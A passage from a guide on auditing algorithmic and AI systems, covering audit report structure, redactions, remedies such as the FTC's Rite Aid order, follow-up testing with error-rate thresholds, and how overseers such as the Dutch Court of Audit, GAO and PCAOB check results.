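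Lack of money does not fully explain the pattern. According to the published records, Canada's institute did not run models in any of the tests either. In a separate study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for an AI evaluation that researchers elsewhere designed and analysed. The whole study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. A South African project kept control of its language evaluation using university hardware and some rented computing, although it depended on volunteers.

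Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. In a test of how chatbots respond to distress, Kenyan clinicians could then decide which Kiswahili phrases signal danger, run the conversations themselves and publish the failures they find.

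## Reporting findings and requiring correction

A reviewer can find a serious failure and still change very little, as happened to the Dutch Ombudsman in the childcare benefits scandal. A good report names someone who must act on each serious finding and states what the reviewer left out.

### What the report should contain

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to set out its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and to explain any exclusions, including those caused by refused access. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), adds the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it represents. The kind of use matters because a chatbot that is safe with typical users may not be safe with malicious ones.

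| Part | What to include |
|---|---|
| Purpose and scope | The systems, versions, uses and dates examined; every exclusion, who asked for it and why |
| Access | What the reviewer requested, what the auditee provided and what it refused |
| Criteria | The claim and threshold for each test, and the date the reviewer fixed them |
| Methods | Enough detail for another reviewer to repeat the tests |
| Findings | Failures in order of severity, then the criteria that the system met |
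| Uncertainty | Margins of error, missing data and any evidence that would change the conclusion |
| Disagreements | Disputes with the auditee and among the reviewers |
| Conflicts of interest | Who chose and paid the reviewer, and any other ties |
| Corrective actions | A specific change for each failure, with an owner and a deadline |

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already follow part of this structure. The 86-page report that X (2025) published keeps the auditor's report separate from the management's statement, describes the nature, timing and results of the tests, and lists the auditor's conclusions by article of the law.

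Reviewers should define severity to suit the review. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an issue was minor if it was very unlikely to change Anthropic's main conclusion, significant if it cast real doubt on a claim but did not overturn the main conclusion, and critical if it was likely to change that conclusion. That scale works for checking an argument about safety. A review of a welfare system should instead rank failures by how badly they harm people, whether the harm can be reversed and whether it is still happening. The number of people affected matters too, but it should not decide the ranking alone, because a confusing letter to 10,000 claimants could then rank above a fault that leaves 18 without food money.

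### A model finding

This finding uses the earlier example of the benefits agency with 60 deaf claimants. The details are invented.

| Part | Finding 3: The system wrongly stops payments to deaf claimants |
|---|---|
| Severity | Critical. People are losing the income they live on, and the fault is still active. |
| Criterion | The rate of wrongly stopped payments among deaf claimants is no more than two percentage points above the rate among other claimants. |
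| Version and period | Version 4.2, from 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
| Method | The reviewer read the files of all 60 claimants known to be deaf and of 1,000 others chosen at random. |
| Result | The agency wrongly stopped payments to 18 deaf claimants (30%) and 20 of the others (2%). |
| Cause | The software treats a missed phone call as a refusal to cooperate. This explains 17 of the 18 cases. The reviewer could not explain the other one. |
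| Uncertainty | The true rate for other claimants is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Some deaf claimants may never have told the agency, so it may have harmed more than 18. |
| Access refused | The agency withheld call recordings. The reviewer used call logs, which show missed calls equally well. |
| Agency's reply | The agency accepts the figures but says that five of the 18 also ignored a letter. |
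| Reviewer's response | The agency sent those letters after it had stopped the payments. The finding stands. |
| Immediate action | The head of payments switches off the missed-call rule within two working days. |
| Repair | The benefits director restores and repays all 18 claimants within ten working days, and within 60 days reopens every earlier case in which the rule stopped a payment. |
| Closing test | The reviewer submits 50 cases with missed calls, and none leads to a stopped payment. |

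An action such as "improve communication with disabled claimants" would be much weaker, because the agency could hold a training day and declare it complete. The repair also covers past cases without waiting for claimants to apply, since many will not know why their money stopped.

### Correcting facts without controlling conclusions

Auditees often know things a reviewer has missed, so they should see the draft. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors, supply missing context and respond to preliminary conclusions at fixed points. The final record would include the company's objections and the reviewer's answers. If the two sides still disagree, the dispute could go to arbitration, as long as this does not significantly delay the audit.

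Reviewers need to distinguish carefully between correcting a fact and changing a conclusion. If an agency can show that its tool scored 4,000 applicants, not 5,000, the reviewer should correct the number and recalculate anything that depends on it. If the agency wants a finding changed from "critical" to "moderate", the reviewer should publish the request and decide independently whether to make the change.

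The number of criticisms in a review can fall considerably before publication. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues with Anthropic's report, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the final issues were new, and Anthropic had fixed some of the earlier ones by revising its report. The revisions improved the report, but a reader who saw only the final count would think the company's original reasoning was stronger than it was.

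Publishing both versions of a review solves this problem. METR (2026) released two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, each with an appendix on the differences. When it later updated its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR (2026) again published both versions, and recommended that readers use the original because it assessed the report as first received.

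The auditee needs to understand that seeing a draft does not mean approving it. In its early 2026 study of four AI companies, METR sent the companies the public report a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits in response to their comments. But the companies had earlier been given a chance to approve which of their non-public information the report could contain, and until then any of them could have left the study without the public finding out. A right to leave silently is worse than most redactions because it can hide an entire review.

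### Marking redactions

A redaction shows only that something is missing. Readers also need to know how much the auditee had removed, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. The reviewer could replace the missing text with a note such as: "We removed two paragraphs at the company's request to protect a training method. They are the main support for finding 4." A careful reader would then place less weight on finding 4, or at least know that they were relying on the reviewer's judgment.

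METR judged Anthropic's 2025 redactions by how much they removed, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred and, at METR's suggestion, described some of the missing evidence in general terms. Such descriptions are often possible even when the exact figures are secret.

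A single statement about redactions across the whole report is less informative than a note at each one. In its 2026 study, METR assured readers that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. After OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, listed the redactions in reply to a question on an internet forum. They included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and Sato wrote that none affected the conclusions. This list was useful but should have been in the report.

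The permitted reasons for redaction should also be narrow. The AI Evaluator Forum would limit them to protecting intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and would set a time limit on the redaction process.

Someone other than the reviewer should be able to check the redactions. The DSA, whose text appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms that redact an audit report to send the complete version to the regulators. The European Commission expects them to justify each redaction thoroughly. The DSA's rule is stronger than the one in Illinois, where even state officials have a right only to the redacted copy.

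Regulators themselves can be too secretive. The European Ombudsman found maladministration when the European Commission applied a general presumption against releasing a platform's risk assessment. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the document individually and give the widest possible access to it.

### Remedies and the Rite Aid order

This table lists remedies from mildest to most severe. The last column shows how each appeared in the case of Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for shoplifters.

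| Remedy | Evidence that justifies it | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A plausible weakness, with little sign of harm so far | The order imposed duties instead |
| Binding correction | A breach of a criterion and a workable way to fix it | Tests, training, notices and complaint handling for any future biometric security system |
| Compensation and reopening of past decisions | Records that connect the fault to particular people | No payment |
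| Suspension | Credible signs of serious harm that would continue during the investigation | A duty to stop using a system if its accuracy is unproven or serious risks remain |
| Withdrawal | Serious harm that correction has failed to stop or is unlikely to stop | A five-year ban on facial recognition in shops and online |
| Deletion of data or models | Improper collection or use of data, which a model built from the data would carry forward | Deletion of the images and everything derived from them |

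The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The system compared shoppers with tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, of people the company suspected of crimes. It produced thousands of false matches, sometimes with people whose suspected offences had taken place thousands of miles away. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones.

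Staff acting on these alerts followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* reports that one of the people searched was an 11-year-old girl.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, ask its suppliers whether they had, or track false matches afterwards. A later version let staff report bad matches, but the company did not make sure they did. On these allegations, an order to improve the system would have been too weak, because nobody knew how often it was wrong and the company had shown little interest in finding out for eight years.

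The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos and videos, along with any "data, models, or algorithms" derived from them even in part, and to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. Within 60 days, the company also had to identify the other companies that had received the material and tell them to delete it. This requirement did not cover government bodies, so the police could keep any pictures Rite Aid had given them.

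The order required Rite Aid to test any other biometric security system under realistic conditions before using it, and every year after that. The tests had to measure whether errors varied by characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, alone or in combination. At least once a month, staff would have to remove any image that had led to two or more errors. Shoppers would get a written notice when the company added them to a database or took harmful action because of a match, with exceptions for safety. Rite Aid could run these tests itself, while the independent assessments the order required covered its information security.

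The case is weaker as a model for compensation. Retail Dive reports that the settlement included no financial penalty and that an FTC spokesperson blamed a 2021 Supreme Court decision for removing one of the agency's best tools for obtaining money. A shopper whom staff had wrongly accused in front of her family got nothing from the settlement.

The ban also came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the technology. By then, only the requirements for deletion and future systems could make much difference, and the company closed its last stores in 2025. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court tested the FTC's evidence at trial, so the order reflects the FTC's own view of what that evidence justified.

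A regulator need not impose measures in order of severity. Suspension is easier to reverse than withdrawal, so a regulator can justify it on less evidence and should use it early if people are being hurt. For a benefits system, the regulator should suspend the system's power to stop payments and keep the payments running. Deletion should usually come last. It protects people from further use of their data, but it can destroy the records they need to claim compensation, so a court or regulator should first secure a sealed copy of the relevant evidence.

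### Does publicity change systems?

Many reviewers have no power to give orders and can only hope that publishing their findings will lead to correction. The best-known evidence that this can work is now old and concerns facial analysis. For *Gender Shades*, an MIT Media Lab study published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed whether a face was male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. On lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's product had an error rate of 0.0% and IBM's 0.3%. On darker-skinned women, error rates for the three products ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

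Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, original audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
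| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, but IBM's product still misclassified about one in six of them.

The timing and pattern suggest that the audit had an effect, but the comparison cannot prove it. The audited companies were not a random sample, and they may already have planned some of the updates. Without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell whether their products had also improved. The audited companies could also have tuned their software to the kind of photograph in the test. VentureBeat reports that Microsoft expanded its training data in June 2018 to cover more skin tones, ages and genders, which would help beyond the test. Amazon said it had made a significant update that November, after the researchers had tested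 its product.

The results also don't cover children, disabled people or other groups left out of the test. Guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching a face to a list of suspects, so Rite Aid's system could have failed just as badly even if its supplier had come first in this table. Publicity also probably puts more pressure on a company with competitors than on a welfare agency, because claimants can't switch to another agency.

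### When a favourable audit misleads

Publicity can also help an organisation that has passed a narrow test. If an audit of a hiring tool finds similar results for men and women, the vendor may advertise the tool as "independently audited for bias". A disabled applicant would reasonably take that to include disability. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how managers, too, may see a passing result and assume that they have dealt with the risk, without asking "what exactly passed?"

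Totals can also be misleading. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive opinions in DSA audits rose from 72% to 79% in the second year, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may be complying better, or may have learned what auditors want to see. KPMG also warns that Commission investigations still limit the audits' overall conclusions, so the figures may be least informative about the platforms' most doubtful conduct.

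The reviewer can make misuse of a finding harder by stating its main limitation in the same sentence as the conclusion: "Version 4.2 met the criterion for sex; we did not test disability, age or race." The contract should require the auditee to quote that sentence in full whenever it mentions the audit, and should let the reviewer publicly correct misleading claims.

A company may offer an audit in court as proof that it took reasonable care. Supporters of legal credit for audited firms argue that without it, an audit mostly creates legal risk, since a firm that never checks for bias has no embarrassing report to hand over. Some legal protection would reward firms for checking and might persuade them to give auditors more access.

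One objection to letting audits protect companies from liability is that companies would buy the protection as cheaply as they could, by hiring a lenient auditor and keeping the scope narrow. An injured person could then lose a case because of a report they had no part in and perhaps cannot read in full. As a compromise, California's SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence.

It seems right to count an audit in a company's favour, but only if an independent reviewer examined the version and the type of harm at issue, the court can see the whole report, and the company made the corrections on time. Even then, the audit is a better reason to reduce a fine than to reduce compensation, because a claimant who wrongly lost three months' income has lost the same amount whether or not the agency had been audited.

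## Following up and checking the reviewers

An agency that has written a new policy may report a finding as resolved while claimants are still losing money. The reviewer should therefore decide when to close a finding.

### Closing a finding

1. Get evidence that the change happened, such as a dated software record and cases that staff have handled since.
2. Repeat the original test with the same criterion and threshold but new cases, because the auditee may have fixed only the cases it knew about.
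3. Repeat the comparison for every group in the first review, and ask advice organisations about new problems.
4. Return on a fixed date, and reopen the finding if the results have worsened.

In the example of the deaf claimants, the closing test used 50 cases with missed calls. Passing it would show only that the agency had switched off the missed-call rule, and another rule might still treat an unanswered voicemail as a refusal. Six months later, the reviewer should read the files of all 60 deaf claimants again. If the error rate for other claimants is still 2%, the criterion allows 4% for deaf claimants. Three wrongly stopped payments among the 60 would be an error rate of 5%, which is enough to reopen the finding.

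A correction can also move the harm to other people. Amsterdam's model began to wrongly flag more women after it was reweighted. If the benefits agency replaces phone calls with letters so that deaf claimants keep their income, homeless claimants may lose theirs instead.

### When to review again

| Trigger | Warning sign | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | A new version, retraining or a different cut-off | Every test that the change could affect |
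| New use or population | A score for scheduling appointments starts to stop payments, or another city adopts it | The scope, criteria and group comparisons |
| Shifting data | Applicants' incomes or the share of people flagged move away from the baseline | Accuracy tests on a new random sample |
| More successful appeals | Tribunals overturn more decisions per 1,000 | A reading of the overturned cases, then a search for similar ones |
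| Incident | Serious harm or a near miss, including at another organisation with the same product | Tests of the safeguard that failed |

The auditee should have to report changes to the model or its use before they take effect, since a reviewer may not notice them from outside. A fixed expiry date helps when the auditee fails to report a change. Dutch police, for example, must stop using a profile for spotting suspicious vehicles after a year at most, according to *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, a 2026 audit of the justice ministry by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer).

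### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose an agency has corrected its software, and a reviewer then reads 3,000 randomly chosen decisions to stop payments. Of these, 120 are wrong, so the baseline error rate is 4%. From then on, the reviewer reads a random 500 decisions each month and expects about 20 errors. The standard deviation, which measures the usual variation between months, is:

√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4 errors

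The reviewer sets a warning level at 29 errors a month, which is two standard deviations above the expected number, and an alert level at 34, which is three standard deviations above it. A new review begins if errors reach 34 in one month or at least 29 in each of two consecutive months.

| Month | Errors in 500 decisions | Rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 18 | 3.6% | None |
| February | 23 | 4.6% | None |
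| March | 30 | 6.0% | Look for an obvious cause |
| April | 19 | 3.8% | None |
| May | 24 | 4.8% | None |
| June | 31 | 6.2% | Look for an obvious cause |
| July | 33 | 6.6% | Begin a new review |

March is weak evidence that the error rate has changed. Even if the true rate stayed at 4%, about 3% of months would reach 29 errors by chance, so the chance of at least one such month in a year is roughly one in three. Two such months in a row are much stronger evidence, because chance would produce them in only about one pair of consecutive months in 1,000. The reviewer should still draw a new sample to estimate the current rate, since the observed rate in months that set off an alert tends to be higher than the true rate.

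Because these rules wait for strong evidence, they would take about three months on average to start a review if the true rate rose to 6%. By then, an agency that stops 5,000 payments a month would have wrongly stopped about 300 more than at the baseline rate. A lower threshold would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, which seems worth accepting when people are losing the money they live on.

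The total number of errors can also stay the same while one group does much worse. Suppose 50 of the 500 decisions each month concern disabled claimants. If errors in those decisions rise from two to seven while errors in the rest fall from 18 to 13, the total is still 20, but the error rate for disabled claimants has risen from 4% to 14%. If the underlying rate were still 4%, seven or more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 200.

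Reviewers who track many groups should expect more false alarms. With ten groups and a 3% monthly chance of a false warning in each, they would get at least one in about a quarter of months. Taking a second sample from the affected group is better than ignoring the warning.

### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) developed a set of basic requirements for government algorithms, because the government had none. The next year it applied them to nine algorithms in use. Its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), groups the requirements under governance and accountability, data and model, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles included in all four. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

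| Result | What the algorithms did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three passed | Matched traffic fines to addresses; alerted councils to possible errors in welfare payments; helped decide who was medically fit to drive | The agencies had controls for all the important risks |
| Three failed, mainly on IT management | Helped assess housing benefit, state pensions and business support during the pandemic | The agencies could not show that only the right staff had access |
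| Three failed on several points | Predicted where crime would occur; checked passport photos; searched for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Problems included missing bias checks, poor agreements with suppliers and weak IT controls |

The identity data office had outsourced its passport-photo software without clear terms and could not check for itself whether the software judged photos correctly. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) points out that this could lead to discrimination. Most of the nine organisations did not check for bias at all.

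The auditors chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or seemed likely to have problems, so the results do not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. All three that passed were technically simple. The audit mainly examined whether agencies controlled risks, so a pass did not show how many people an algorithm had treated wrongly.

### What happened after the audit

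The minister for digitisation promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings, but the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. In the government's formal reply, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), the interior ministry (BZK) said the problem with the passport-photo supplier was already resolved and that it had received no complaints. Neither statement could replace a new test, since someone whose photo the software rejects may take another one instead of complaining.

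The police formed a working group on the recommendations, and the minister responsible asked them to keep better records of their bias checks, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. But the police disputed the criteria. In a later answer (Tweede Kamer, 2022), they argued that the auditors had applied general privacy law instead of the law on police data, and that the crime-prediction system did not need a formal privacy assessment. Agreeing on the applicable law before the audit might have avoided that dispute.

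The Court of Audit does not appear to have published a repeat test of any of the six algorithms that failed. Its later audits mostly cover different systems, so they offer only indirect evidence of whether the failures were corrected. In 2026 it checked 48 risks in iTrechter, the police system that uses the one-year profiles to search for suspicious behaviour in data from roadside cameras and other sensors. The police managed most of the risks well or partly, and a prosecutor had to approve each profile. But the police had not carried out a legally required privacy assessment, and their procedure for approving profiles did not address indirect discrimination.

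The police team that used iTrechter on main roads also did not track what happened after the system flagged a vehicle, so nobody could tell how often officers acted on an alert or how often they found anything. The missing privacy assessment resembles the 2022 finding, but it doesn't prove that the police ignored a correction they had accepted, because it concerns a different system and they had disputed the earlier finding.

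Wider progress also looks limited. In a 2024 survey, the Court of Audit found 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The agencies had not properly assessed the risks of about half, and only 5% appeared in the public register, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

A government letter confirms that the Court of Audit examines three algorithms in its yearly audit (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). At that rate, it would need 40 years to examine the 120 systems in regular use in 2024. It could reserve some of its three yearly examinations for systems that have already failed, or require agencies to pay for independent repeat tests.

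### Why counting recommendations is not enough

Public audit offices often measure their success by how many recommendations agencies carry out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that agencies and Congress had implemented 77% of its past recommendations in the 2025 fiscal year, against a target of 80%. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains that the office generally checks progress at least once a year and publishes the status of open recommendations.

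The rate was 70% in 2024, but much of the apparent improvement may come from a change in the measure. From 2025, GAO allowed five years for implementation instead of four, because complex problems often involve several agencies. The longer period may be fairer, but the two figures are not directly comparable, and five years is a long time for someone whose benefits have stopped.

Even a rate of 100% would not show that people were better off, because the measure counts a new form the same as repaying thousands of claimants. An agency can also carry out a recommendation that does not solve the problem.

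GAO measures benefits separately and requires evidence that its work led to them. In 2025 it recorded $62.7 billion in financial benefits and 1,295 other benefits. The financial benefits are generally lower costs or higher revenue for the government, and claimants can lose money when the government saves it. The other benefits include both improvements to patient safety and better procedures. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives the example of procedures for overseeing an AI tool that detects personal information at the Department of Homeland Security. These procedures may protect people's privacy, but to find out, an auditor would have to compare the tool's mistakes before and after the procedures were introduced.

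### How inspectors check financial auditors

Reviewers make mistakes, so someone has to check their work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, every year for those with the most clients and at least once every three years for the others. Its inspectors choose a sample of audits, mostly by risk and partly at random, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

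The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
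| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency means the auditor did not have enough evidence, so the client's accounts may still have been correct. The rates do not describe all of a firm's audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. The combined rate for the first four firms in the table, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Inspectors examined 64 audits at each firm that year.

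EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's combined improvement at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that the recent trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Better audits or softer inspections could explain the difference.

The sceptical explanation is plausible because the PCAOB has come under heavy political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB's budget was cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%.

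PCAOB enforcement has also fallen, from 51 disciplinary actions in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to stop requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Its chair also wants inspectors to make more use of the firms' own assessments when choosing what to examine, though he says this could let them inspect more audits.

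None of this proves that anyone weakened the inspection reports. Firms can challenge a draft before publication, and the law keeps those exchanges secret, so outsiders cannot see whether the board removed any findings. The Big Four's rate was also only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), so 8% looks less unusual. A second team could settle much of the question by inspecting some of the same audits without knowing the original results.

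The PCAOB still has a useful way to press firms to improve. It initially keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private, but publishes them if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) did this with two reports in September. An overseer of AI auditors could copy that rule for weaknesses in training or record-keeping, but should immediately publish any failure that may have left the public in danger.

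### How to check AI reviewers

An oversight body should repeat a random sample of each reviewer's work, as well as the audits that look risky. The random sample gives an error rate that can be compared from year to year, while the risky audits are more likely to reveal serious failures. Inspectors should rerun some tests from the original data, because the records can look complete even when a test wasn't done properly.

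Even if inspectors repeat 20 randomly chosen audits and find no serious errors, the reviewer could still be making serious errors in almost 14% of audits (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Frontier developers have too few audits to provide even that sample, so inspectors should repeat selected tests within each audit. They could also give reviewers a practice system with known faults and count how many the reviewers find.

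The oversight body should publish each reviewer's errors with the number of audits it checked and how it chose them. It should accept complaints from affected people, auditees and the reviewer's own staff, and investigate patterns even when it cannot prove an individual complaint.

A reviewer who concealed a failure or invented evidence should face suspension, and California's rules for verification organisations already provide for suspension on several grounds. The oversight body should then recheck the reviewer's recent reports, because people may still be relying on them.

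Reviewers need outside checks too. Other national audit offices have evaluated the Netherlands Court of Audit, which tracks their recommendations in an annex to its 2024 annual report. These evaluations work best when the visiting auditors can choose which files to read.

### Measuring whether oversight works

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Time from the first harm to the date a reviewer or authority recognised it | A reviewer who uncovers an old failure makes the average worse |
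| Time to correction | Time from recognition to a successful repeat test | The average leaves out findings that are still open |
| Repeat failures | Closed findings that fail again within two years ÷ all findings closed | A reviewer who never returns will record none |
| People compensated | People fully repaid ÷ people harmed | An agency can improve the figure by not looking for more victims |
| Harms that the review missed | Serious harms that courts, journalists or claimants found in systems after a favourable review | A low number may mean that nobody looked |

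These measures would have exposed failures that a count of completed reviews would miss. Detection took more than ten years in the Dutch student grants case. In the Robodebt case, 32 months passed between the tribunal's ruling against averaging and the government's decision to stop relying on it alone. The full time to correction was longer, because it should be measured until people get their money back.

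An oversight body should publish the median and longest times, along with the age of every serious finding still open. It should also publish both the number of people harmed and the share compensated, since a 90% compensation rate could leave ten people or 10,000 without compensation.

Someone other than the original reviewer should count the harms that the review missed. New York City's own checks under its hiring law looked reassuring until state auditors repeated them.
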